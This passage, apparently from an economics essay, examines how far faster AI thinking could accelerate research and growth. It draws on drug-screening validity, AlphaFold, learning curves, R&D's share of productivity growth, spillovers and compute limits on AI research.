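Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.75 is worth as much as screening a thousand times as many candidates.

The effect grows when candidates have to pass several tests. Scannell and Bosley simulate four tests in a row, each of which a tenth of the original candidates would pass. If all the correlations are 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for each real success, and 9% of those that pass every test are failures. If the correlations are 0.3, it screens about 739, and 52% of those that pass every test are failures.

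Better thinking could help here, because an AI that found more predictive tests could achieve more than a warehouse of robots. But nobody can be sure how well a test predicts results in patients until they have patient results to compare it with. Scannell and Bosley call the predictive validity of a new test "an educated guess at best". Scannell also argues, in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that an AI fed with data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second.

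Scannell and Bosley suspect that falling predictive validity, or how well results in animal and laboratory models correlate with results in humans, explains much of Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. Companies use the more predictive models to find good drugs, then move on to diseases with worse models. Scannell and Singh (2025) still consider this the core problem in *The predictive validity crisis*. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because companies rarely know how predictive their models are.

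Predictive validity also limits how far many rough tests can replace one careful test. Averaging 100 rough tests cuts their random error to a tenth, but it doesn't remove an error they all share. For example, a thousand experiments on mice can give a very reliable result for mice that still doesn't hold for people.

### What AlphaFold shortened

AlphaFold, the best-known case of a computer replacing a measurement, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that laboratories would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output, or about 1,500 hours per protein. They also note that experiments can show details that matter for drugs but are missing from AlphaFold's predictions.

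*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* finds that the rate at which biologists determined protein structures by experiment hardly changed after July 2021, when they gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost at once. If the predictions were a full substitute for experiments, biologists would have had much less reason to keep doing them.

Google DeepMind (2025), the company that built AlphaFold, reports a more favourable result from the Innovation Growth Lab, which compared AlphaFold's impact with that of typical structural biology and other recent advances. Researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The total could still have stayed flat, for example, if the more productive laboratories took up AlphaFold first. Neither result suggests that experiments declined. Agrawal and colleagues also cite evidence that specialist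 laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to check and interpret its predictions.

AlphaFold mainly shortened the step from a protein's chemical sequence to its probable shape, often for proteins whose shapes nobody would have measured. Most of the 300 billion hours are work that would never have happened, so the figure greatly overstates the time AlphaFold saved. Its predictions can still be very useful to someone who needs one of those shapes, but they do not shorten the later trials in patients.

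### Simulations and measurements

Like AlphaFold, other simulations depend on measurements. Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Agrawal and colleagues recount that critics doubted the suggested materials would bind carbon dioxide well enough. One critic wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that they had set out to try more advanced methods, not to identify new materials conclusively.

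GNoME, another AI system, sorted through more than two million possible crystals and picked out 380,000 that should be stable. This saved a great deal of computing, because researchers no longer had to simulate the unpromising ones. GNoME did much less to reduce the work of making and testing crystals. A laboratory that tested ten a day would need about a century to test them all, and a stable crystal may not be useful.

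Kelly objects that people have to check simulations in calendar time. *Think Twice* answers that they need to check each part of a model only once, and can then run that part millions of times faster than real life, much as engineers now design large bridges by calculation. I think this is right about bridges, and about the robots that Yudkowsky and Soares say sometimes learn to move entirely in simulation, because the physics of moving objects is well known. Nobody knows the rules of a human cell nearly as well, so a simulated cell may go wrong just where a new drug does something unexpected.

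### Learning more from each experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were scarce and thinking abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analysing their results. People already do something similar with space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that software engineers try things constantly because mistakes do little harm, while the builders of a probe plan for years, pack in as many experiments as they can and include instruments they can reprogram from Earth.

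Combining tests can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose about ten of 1,000 blood samples have an infection. A laboratory could test each sample separately, or mix them in groups of ten and retest only the samples in positive groups. Mixing takes 100 tests at first and about 96 afterwards, about a fifth as many as testing each sample separately. But it takes two rounds instead of one, so it saves equipment rather than time. If 30% of the samples had the infection, nearly every group would test positive, and the laboratory would need more tests than if it had tested each sample separately.

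Building for every possible outcome can avoid the wait for an experiment. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. This approach works well when there are only two possibilities and it is easy to prepare for both. It doesn't work for a drug company with ten candidate molecules, because the company can't give patients all of them.

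Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Better methods and equipment let them map most of the genome in the last two years. The example shows that people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a speed-up of about 15%, and much of that gain came from better machines.

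### Laboratories that run themselves

High-throughput screening machines have carried out large numbers of small experiments for years. *Think Twice* describes one that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Self-driving laboratories also automate the choice of experiments. An AI system proposes a test, a robot runs it, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one.

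Fast tests also change the best way to search. In the example of ten molecules, a company whose tests took a year would probably test the best four at once, with a 36% chance of success. If a test took a day, the company could try one molecule at a time, use each result to improve its later choices, and still finish in under four days on average. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that laboratories tend towards one of two systems, slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence, and that some could get stuck in the first even when the second would be better for society.

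Faster thinking speeds up research far more when tests are short. Suppose a robot needs one day to run a test, and people need six days to analyse the result and choose the next test. Doubling their thinking speed would shorten each round from seven days to four, making research 75% faster. If the test took a year, the same doubling would still save three days per round, but research would be less than 1% faster.

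Governments have begun to pay for such laboratories. Canada awarded one of its largest federal research grants in 2023 to automating chemistry research. Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report that the OPAL project in the United States coordinates autonomous laboratories that test biological designs. Robots can't make cells grow any faster, though, and Agrawal and colleagues think people will still have to tell real discoveries from errors introduced by the robots' instruments.

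### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the growth equation to estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. Even on their conservative assumptions, the research effort of AI systems would grow ten-million-fold in the decade after those systems matched human researchers.

To allow for experiments, they assign 70% of research to thinking and 30% to physical work and equipment. If the physical part didn't grow, thinking would have to grow about 43% faster to have the same effect, and they expect AI to manage that easily. This result depends on their assumption that the complementarity parameter θ is 0, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. With θ at −1 and no extra equipment, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort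 to only 3.3 times its present level, which is far too little.

They do expect the physical part to grow. At first people would move into running experiments under the direction of AI, and later robots would take over. That makes the forecast more believable, but it also means a century of progress in a decade may depend on both how fast people can build laboratories and robots and how well AI can think.

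MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less acceleration in particle physics and drug development than in computer science or computational biology. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AI can help most when there are too many possibilities to try one by one, success is easy to define, and there are enough data or a good simulator. These conditions help explain the difference between fields. Mathematics needs no physical tests, while predicting protein shapes meets all three conditions and parts of chemistry and materials science come close.

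Kelly's examples mostly fail the third condition. Physicists have no data on particle collisions at energies that no collider has reached, and their theories may not hold there. No one can yet have data on what a new treatment for ageing does over 20 years. Better thinking could help researchers find an early sign of its effects, but they would still have to wait for the long-term results once to confirm that the sign is reliable.

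## Innovation that comes from making and using things

Manufacturers go on improving a product long after the laboratory has finished with it. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, which found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this *learning by doing*. Workers get quicker, supervisors rearrange the factory floor, and engineers notice which parts keep failing. Wright's rule is:

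cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−w)

Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), and the percentage it takes off is the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 20%, w is 0.32. In this example, a factory's thousandth battery pack costs $10,000:

| Packs made so far | Cost of a pack | Years needed at 1,000 a year | Years needed at 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
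| 2,000 | $8,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,000 | $6,400 | 4 | 2 |
| 8,000 | $5,120 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,000 | $4,096 | 16 | 8 |

If production stays constant, each 20% cut in costs takes twice as long as the one before. Costs keep falling at a steady rate only if production keeps growing. If production grows 10% a year, costs eventually fall by about 3% a year.

The formula doesn't include how fast anyone thinks, so if the engineers think twice as fast but the factory makes the same number of packs, the predicted costs don't change. With production doubled, the faster factory's packs cost 20% less after eight years, so the same money buys 25% more of them. By coincidence, that is close to the 26% that doubling research effort eventually adds to productivity when β is 3.

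Faster thinkers might learn more from each pack, though, for example by tracing a fault from ten returned packs instead of a hundred. If they learned as much from one doubling of production as people now learn from two, the learning rate would rise from 20% to 36%. But they would still have to wait for faults that appear only after years of driving.

The economist Kenneth Arrow built a growth model on this idea in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment. His model has no researchers, and each new machine is better than the last because its makers have learned from all the earlier ones. With a learning exponent of one third, which Arrow cites for aeroplanes, output per worker eventually grows half as fast as the workforce, regardless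 of how quickly people think.

### Learning, research or just time

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that production caused the fall. If output grows by 10% a year, a 20% drop in cost per doubling of output and a 3% drop per year describe the same curve. If better materials from other industries would have cut costs by 1% a year anyway, production accounts for only two of the three percentage points, and the true learning rate is about 14%. Causation can also run the other way, because lower prices raise sales. Companies with rising sales also tend to spend more on research, so research grows along with production.

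Sudden changes in output make the causes easier to separate. American shipyards built thousands of Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell so quickly that the ships became a standard example of learning by doing. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) found from the records that investment in equipment explained part of the productivity gain, and that quality had fallen. Learning still contributed, but less than economists had thought.

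### Trial in the market

A company can learn to make something very cheaply and then find that nobody wants it. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg saw the freedom to try things and fail as a main strength of market economies. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) develop this view in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, arguing that a new company's chance of success is low and can't be known until someone invests. When trials get cheaper, investors can back stranger ideas and drop the failures sooner.

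Online companies run much smaller trials, called A/B tests. They show a change to a random group of customers and compare that group's behaviour with everyone else's. *The sobering truth about the impact of your business ideas* (2021) reports some results second-hand. Netflix considered 90% of its ideas wrong, 90% of ideas at Booking.com failed to improve the company's measures, and as many as 96.1% at Google had no positive effect. The companies probably count failures differently, but most ideas seem to fail, even when they come from people who know the product well.

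So, as with drug trials, judgement about what to test could improve a lot. But the article also compares a maturing business to a climber near the top of a hill, where most steps lead down. The remaining gains tend to be smaller, and an effect half as large takes about four times as many customers to detect. Young companies still have large gains to find but few customers to test them on.

Testing still seems to help young companies. In *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022) followed young technology companies and found that their performance, measured mainly by website visits, improved by 30% to 100% after a year of A/B testing. The few companies that adopted it may also have been better run, so testing may not explain all of the improvement. Timmerman Report's *The value and necessity of tinkering* (2020) cautions that A/B tests may be a poor way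 to judge a completely new product or business model.

### Users as inventors

Many improvements come from the people who use a product. People in eighteenth-century factories told Adam Smith that common workmen had invented some of the machines, according to the Cato Institute's *Innovative Economic Growth*. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, uses the term *lead users* for people who need something before most of the market does and often build it themselves. In a 1976 study of scientific instruments, he found that users had invented and first built about 80% of the most useful improvements. Most of these users were scientists, so their inventions came from both practice and research.

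The economist Robin Hanson uses this kind of evidence against forecasts of a sudden leap in AI. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that "most value comes from many small innovations" and that more useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones. Innovations, he writes, generally "come from diverse users and builders, so the more users the better". On the podcast Manifold, he describes innovation as a few elegant ideas and a lot of messy details that somebody has to work out. If Hanson is right, an AI laboratory with a brilliant idea would still depend on many people elsewhere to make it useful.

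Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that the printing press, the telephone and private property were each a single big change. Hanson replied that private property is a mix of many small innovations, and that researchers have itemized the value of each improvement to devices such as the steam engine. That is a fair answer about steam engines, but it doesn't show that small improvements have to come from practice, and research departments make them too. One reader of the post on the Yudkowsky debate expected an AI researcher to produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week as the best human, even if each was small. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest where people can discover the details only by using the thing.

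### How much growth comes from formal research

If much innovation happens outside laboratories, research should explain only part of productivity growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), total factor productivity in American private business outside farming grew by 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2024. R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of that, or a little over a fifth.

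This 0.2 covers only the benefits that privately funded research brings to firms other than the one that paid for it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D)*. The Bureau counts the paying firm's own benefit as a return on capital, which adds another 0.1 points to growth in output per hour. Neither figure includes publicly funded research.

Epoch AI's essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* adds public research, citing a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens that credits it with about a quarter of productivity growth. Together, private and public research contribute 0.4 points, about half of the growth in total factor productivity and a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Including the 0.1 points that go to those who pay for the research would raise the share of growth in output per hour to about a quarter.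 Epoch AI attributes the rest of productivity growth to better management, learning by doing, the spread of knowledge and other causes.

Diego Comin reaches a low figure by a different method. In *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, Comin (2003) starts from the assumption that companies do research until its cost equals the market value of what they invent. His simplest calculation goes like this:

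1. Companies spend about 2% of the economy's output on research, so each year's inventions are worth about 2% of output.
2. The profits on all existing inventions come to about 5.6% of output a year, which makes the whole stock worth roughly one year's output.
3. Research therefore adds about 2% to the stock each year.
4. A 1% larger stock raises productivity by about 0.1%, so research contributes about 0.2 points of growth.

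With more general assumptions, Comin puts the limit at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of the 2.2% annual productivity growth since the Second World War. The version published in the *Journal of Economic Growth* (Comin 2004) keeps this limit.

One objection to Comin's limit is that an invention may be worth far more to society than to its inventor. Comin answers that if new products were that useful to the companies buying them, demand would be higher and firms would spend more on research. This holds for inventions that people have to buy, such as machines, but not for knowledge that a company can use without buying anything, a possibility Comin explicitly leaves out. His limit is therefore probably too low.

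Economists who try to count all these benefits, known as *spillovers*, get much higher figures. They compare firms or industries that do or use more research with those that do or use less. Comin reports that they estimate the total return at 70% to 100% a year, so a dollar of research raises annual output by 70 cents to a dollar. With research spending at 1.6% of GDP, that is 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points of growth a year, enough to account for all the growth in total factor productivity.

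Comin doubts these studies because a well-managed company is likely both to become more productive and to do more research. When economists allow for lasting differences between firms or industries, the estimated effect of research almost disappears. But this adjustment may remove too much, because a company that has done a lot of research for decades also counts as lastingly different. The official figure also depends on a rate of return that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to assume, and Comin notes that it chose one well below most published estimates.

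Many claims about research exceed even the high estimates. The Breakthrough Institute's *Does R&D Drive Economic Growth?* examines the claim that federally funded research produced half of American growth after the Second World War. If that were true, $3.9 trillion of spending from 1953 to 2007 would have produced $153 trillion of extra output, or about $40 per dollar spent. The essay traces such claims partly to a misreading of the economist Robert Solow, who attributed much of growth to "technical change". Solow explained in 1957 that he meant any shift in what an economy can produce from given inputs, including shifts caused by better education.

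### What doubling research would add

If research accounts for 30% of productivity growth, doubling its results raises productivity growth by 30%, for example from 1% to 1.3% a year. The table shows the same calculation for the main estimates.

| Estimate | Growth to explain, per year | Due to research | Growth if research results doubled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, spillovers from private research | 0.9% (total factor productivity) | 0.2 points | 1.1% | 22% |
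| Epoch AI, private and public research | 0.8% (total factor productivity) | 0.4 points | 1.2% | 50% |
| Epoch AI, private and public research | 1.9% (output per hour) | 0.4 points | 2.3% | 21% |
| Comin, upper limit | 2.2% (labour productivity) | 0.3 to 0.5 points | 2.5% to 2.7% | 14% to 23% |
| Charles Jones | 1.3% (total factor productivity) | 1.0 point | 2.3% | 77% |

Doubling research speed would double productivity growth only if research caused all of that growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume. Attributing 30% to 80% of total factor productivity growth to research seems reasonable, since the lower estimates omit some benefits of research and the higher ones probably include gains from good management. The increase in growth would also fade after the first year as further gains became harder to find.

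Epoch AI concludes that AI will do more for the economy by automating ordinary work than by speeding up research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so doubling all labour would raise output by about 52%. Epoch AI thinks the elasticity for research is about a fifth of that, so doubling research would raise output by about 9%. Even if research caused all productivity growth, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%.

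This comparison weakens the case for research less than it seems to. By the same figures, doubling research labour takes a twentieth as many extra workers and has about a fifth of the effect, so each AI worker would eventually add roughly four times as much in research as elsewhere. Companies may still use most AI workers elsewhere, because other firms get much of the benefit of research. Epoch AI also makes this point, and concedes that a technology that only automated research, but did so entirely, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. If today's research contributes 0.4 points, adding two more would take about six times today's research results.

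The essay also predicts that AI will take over most other jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. Epoch AI listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, but for only one of the five most important. Some of the others, such as planning and directing studies, look easier to automate now that AI agents can run long projects on a computer, but preparing tissue samples still takes hands or a robot. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research could matter more strategically even if broad automation adds more to growth, because countries competing for power would automate research on chips, cyber operations and weapons first.

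All these calculations treat research and practice as separate sources of growth, but each affects the other. In the battery example, a factory that has just made its first thousand packs of a new design can cut costs by a further 20% in a year, while one that has made 16,000 packs needs another 16 years. If faster research brought new designs more often, factories would spend more of their time in the early period when costs fall fastest, and growth could rise by more than research's share. But they would also abandon each design sooner, before it became cheap.

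## Ideas that come from outside

A battery company learns from its own laboratory and factory, but other people invented most of the chemistry, software and instruments it uses. Useful ideas can come from distant fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes how scientists sharpened the Hubble Space Telescope's first, blurred pictures with existing algorithms, which were then used in early medical screening.

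A laboratory that doubles its speed can at first draw on a backlog of ideas from outside. Suppose it has 100 waiting, 10 more arrive each year, and it uses 10 a year. At twice the speed it uses 20 a year and runs out after ten years. At ten times the speed it runs out after about 13 months. From then on it can use only 10 a year, however fast it works.

Real laboratories can partly make up for a missing outside idea with work of their own. A simple equation allows for this, with w as the weight of outside ideas in a field's progress:

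pace of a field = (its own research speed)^(1 − w) × (pace of other fields)^w

If w is one half, doubling research speed in that field alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, while doubling it in all fields doubles the pace.

| Weight of outside ideas | Field doubles its speed alone | Field becomes 10 times as fast alone | All fields double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2 times |
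| 50% | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 1.19 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |

These figures assume a complementarity parameter θ of 0. If θ were −1 and the weights were equal, a field that doubled its research speed while other fields stayed the same would progress 1.33 times as fast as before. However much it sped up its own research, it could never progress more than twice as fast.

Other fields also use ideas from the faster one, and some of the gain returns to it. If two fields draw only on each other, with a weight of one half each, doubling research speed in one makes that field 1.59 times as fast and the other 1.26 times as fast. Innovation-network models of AI-driven growth use the same logic.

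Even if AI sped up thinking in every field at once, the problem would remain, because some fields would speed up much more than others. Suppose a software field doubles its own research speed but gets half its ideas from fields that, like the battery project, speed up by only 12%. It would then progress about 50% faster.

### More combinations than anyone can develop

Researchers short of outside ideas could try combining the ones they already have. In *Recombinant growth*, Weitzman (1998) builds a growth model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station cross-pollinates plant varieties. The number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900.

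Suppose one in every hundred pairs of ideas yields a useful new idea, which can then be paired with others. Starting from 100 ideas, the first round adds about 50, and pairing those with each other and with the original 100 adds about 60 more. After five rounds there are about 2,000 ideas, but the fifth round alone requires developing about 142,000 pairs, and the sixth would require 1.9 million. A team that can develop 5,000 pairs a year will get 50 new ideas a year no matter how many pairs are left. Weitzman therefore concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to process "an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

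Faster thinking relaxes this limit in mathematics, but a new battery chemistry still needs a prototype, a test and eventually a production line.

Companies do much of this later work, and some economists think it explains the slowdown in growth. On the LSE Business Review blog, James, Kotak and Tsomocos use the word *innovativity* for an economy's ability to produce innovations, which depends on both the supply of ideas and the capacity to process them. Their example is penicillin. Fleming discovered it in 1928, but drug companies needed years of engineering in the 1930s and 1940s to make it into an effective medicine.

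Total factor productivity in the United States grew 1.9% a year from 1951 to 1969 and 0.8% a year from 1980 to 2019, while research spending rose as a share of GDP. James and colleagues attribute the slowdown to processing. They argue that companies took on more long projects, like those that made Bell Labs famous, when financial markets worked well enough to reward them. Their estimate of innovativity, which uses only financial data and no productivity figures, is low before the market reforms of the 1930s and 1940s, high from 1951 to 1969 and low again after 1980. Average productivity growth followed the same pattern.

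If James and colleagues are right that the capacity to process ideas now limits growth, doubling the supply of ideas would add almost nothing to it. The match is suggestive, but it covers only three periods, which also differed in schooling, trade and much else. They also infer processing capacity from financial markets rather than observing companies develop ideas. Their account does fit Fort and colleagues' finding that patents per research dollar rose while growth slowed.

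### Learning from other people's research

An outside idea is of little use to a company that can't understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one study they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

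Companies that do their own research are therefore better at using other people's. Experience in manufacturing helps too. The one-field example is somewhat too pessimistic because a company that doubles its own research may also get more out of what others publish. If it could use 20% more outside ideas, its pace would rise 1.55-fold instead of 1.41-fold.

But Cohen and Levinthal also conclude that learning is hardest in unfamiliar fields, and that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may never catch up. An AI system trained on most published science starts with far more background knowledge than any company's staff, so it should ease this problem considerably. Its advantage is smaller for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a particular coating machine jams. Cohen and Levinthal add that people who share a specialised language communicate well with each other but can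 become closed to outside ideas, which might also happen in a laboratory staffed by copies of one AI.

Economists can measure how much companies gain from each other's research, but it is tricky because rivals' research also hurts them. If a competitor invents a better battery, a company may learn from it but also lose customers to it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects by measuring how close firms are in technology and in the market. It uses the kinds of patents they hold for the first measure and the industries they sell in for the second.

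The researchers measured how close two firms are in technology by the correlation between their patent portfolios. If one firm has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, and another has all its patents in batteries, their closeness is 0.71. A research stock of $100 million at the second firm then adds $71 million to the pool from which the first can learn. The researchers calculated this pool and a similar one for market rivals for each of 705 American firms, then compared both with the firms' later performance.

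They found that the learning effect was much larger than the loss to rivals, and that the total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm paying for the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the study to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They put the return on additional research at 14% for the firm and 58% for society. The spillovers rose temporarily during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, but were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

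Both studies largely avoid Comin's objection about well-managed firms by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to a firm's management.

If all firms were alike, each would gain from the others about as much as it gave them, so about three quarters of a firm's benefit from research (44 of the 58 points) would come from other firms. That suggests a weight for outside ideas nearer 75% than 50%. With a weight of 75%, a firm that doubled its research speed while the others did not would gain only 19%. This is a loose inference, because the returns measure output, not the pace of research. The samples also cover only listed companies with patents, which leaves out whatever firms learn from universities.

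Whole fields depend on each other in a similar way. In a 2016 study, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr used citations among 1.8 million American patents to map these links. They combined the map for 1975 to 1994 with patent growth in the fields that each field drew on, and predicted well where patenting would grow after 1995. Related fields may also grow together because customers want products from both, so learning between fields may not explain all of the shared growth.

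### The burden of knowledge

Before researchers can combine ideas, they have to learn them, and there are more to learn every year. In 2009 Benjamin Jones called this the *burden of knowledge*. In a later lecture, *Human Capital and Innovation* (2022), he says that people respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly. But longer training leaves less time for research, and narrow specialists need colleagues to cover what they haven't learned.

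Jones shows how this could produce the difficulty exponent in the growth equation. Suppose existing knowledge helps new research as much as in Romer's model, but a researcher's output is proportional to the breadth of their expertise. If productivity doubles, people can afford twice as much education. If the knowledge in each area has become four times as deep, they can master only half as many areas. Research per person then yields half the percentage growth it did before, so the difficulty exponent is 1. For an exponent of 3, knowledge would have to become 16 times as deep with each doubling of productivity, cutting each researcher's breadth to an eighth.

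So ideas can become harder to produce even when there are plenty left to find. The evidence for this burden of knowledge is fairly good. The age at which inventors get their first patent has risen, inventors who work alone have become less likely to switch fields between patents, and teamwork has increased in every field. Researchers also tend to have less impact when they move away from their recent work, and this penalty has grown.

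An ageing population could explain part of the shift towards older inventors, but it can't easily explain why Nobel-winning physicists began doing their great work younger in the early twentieth century, when quantum mechanics replaced much of the field's foundations. They also earned their doctorates younger, and Jones reports that both changes happened only in physics. With less old knowledge to master, young people could reach the frontier sooner.

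Part of the measured difficulty of finding ideas comes from the limits of human learning. An AI system that has already read the literature doesn't need a longer education each decade, which is a good reason to expect more from AI than past research statistics imply.

### Whether AI widens the search or narrows it

AI might bring fields together, for example by giving chemists easy access to useful methods from astronomy. Bazzichi and colleagues ask whether firms would want to use it that way. In their model, firms combine ideas and choose how distant those ideas are from each other. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring bigger advances, and AI makes them easier relative to close ones. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation replaces its own.

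But AI also helps competitors. A bold discovery opens new opportunities for them, so they replace it sooner. In the main simulation, firms choose more distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then shift to safer ones. Knowledge still grows faster throughout, because innovations come more often. With other assumptions, the shift begins at about 25%, and growth peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks. More AI makes firms less adventurous only if bold discoveries help rivals more than modest ones do.

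Bazzichi and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They also describe models by the economist Joshua Gans that predict the opposite order. In those models, moderately capable AI encourages incremental research and only very capable AI encourages bolder work, so theory alone doesn't settle which order is right.

The largest study of actual papers, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), found a narrower focus in research that used AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, checked its classifications against experts', and found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. They then used a second model to represent each paper as a point in a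 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together.

Hao and colleagues measured how much ground a sample of papers covered by the distance from its centre to its most remote paper. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than samples of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations, so individual scientists have good reason to adopt it even if their field becomes narrower.

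The most likely cause is the availability of data. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. In *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026), James Evans, one of the study's authors, says that when everyone pursues the same data-rich problems, they compete over smaller and smaller gains. He regards this as a pattern in AI's recent history that funders could change by paying for new data.

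The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% less ground. The study can't fully establish that AI caused the difference, misses AI use that papers don't mention, and mostly covers methods older than today's language models. Its results are also mixed, since the papers citing a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing other work.

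*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found a more favourable pattern in 1.13 million papers. After allowing for field, year and team size, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of sources, but only 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused. Part of the first result may be automatic, because a biologist who uses AI will probably cite a computing journal alongside biology journals. The two studies are also compatible, since many papers can each combine distant sources and still concentrate on the same few problems.

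AI can also create data where there was none. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that after AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures.

A different worry is that AI will discard outside ideas that people need. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research in two steps: AI condenses existing knowledge, then people use the result to invent. With too little material, people have nothing to combine, and with too much, they can't cope. Between these extremes is what the paper calls an *AI trap*, where people could still use more material but faster progress in AI leaves them with less, so each researcher achieves less. For instance, the grooves that help tyres grip highways came from a design for space shuttle runways, which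 a specialised AI tool might have filtered out as irrelevant to roads.

The trap is milder than its name suggests, because in the model long-run growth rises in proportion to how fast AI improves even inside the trap, though the economy has to put more of its workers into research. The result also depends on people doing all the inventing, and Mi and colleagues grant that AI may come to help with that too. As in the growth equation, a single jump in ability doesn't raise long-run growth.

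## AI research as a test case

AI research avoids most of the delays that slow work on batteries and drugs. Its experiments are computations, so nobody has to breed mice, enrol patients or wait for battery cells to wear out. Its results can also speed up further research. A laboratory that halves the computation needed to run its AI models can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Doubling thinking speed would probably speed up AI research at least as much as research in any other field, except perhaps pure mathematics.

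### Computing as the scarce input

In a typical experiment, researchers train a model in a new way and test whether it has improved, which takes chips and time no matter how good the idea is. To estimate how much this matters, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, while the supply of computing kept growing as before. The five guessed that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast with 900 times as much thinking.

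Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments. They expected larger gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. Training on human feedback works for the language model GPT-3 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested only small models might have discarded it. The five also disagreed about how much more could be learned from large experiments by designing them better. One thought people already choose experiments well, while another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might run more of those.

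Five people are a tiny sample. Forethought found them through its own contacts, and in March 2024, when the interviews took place, none of them had seen today's AI agents. Still, their range covers almost the whole dispute over θ, the complementarity parameter. Suppose thinking and computing matter equally and the amount of computing stays fixed. Before any loss from duplicated work, the pace of progress then rises by these factors:

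| θ | Thinking doubles | 900 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 17 | 1,024 |
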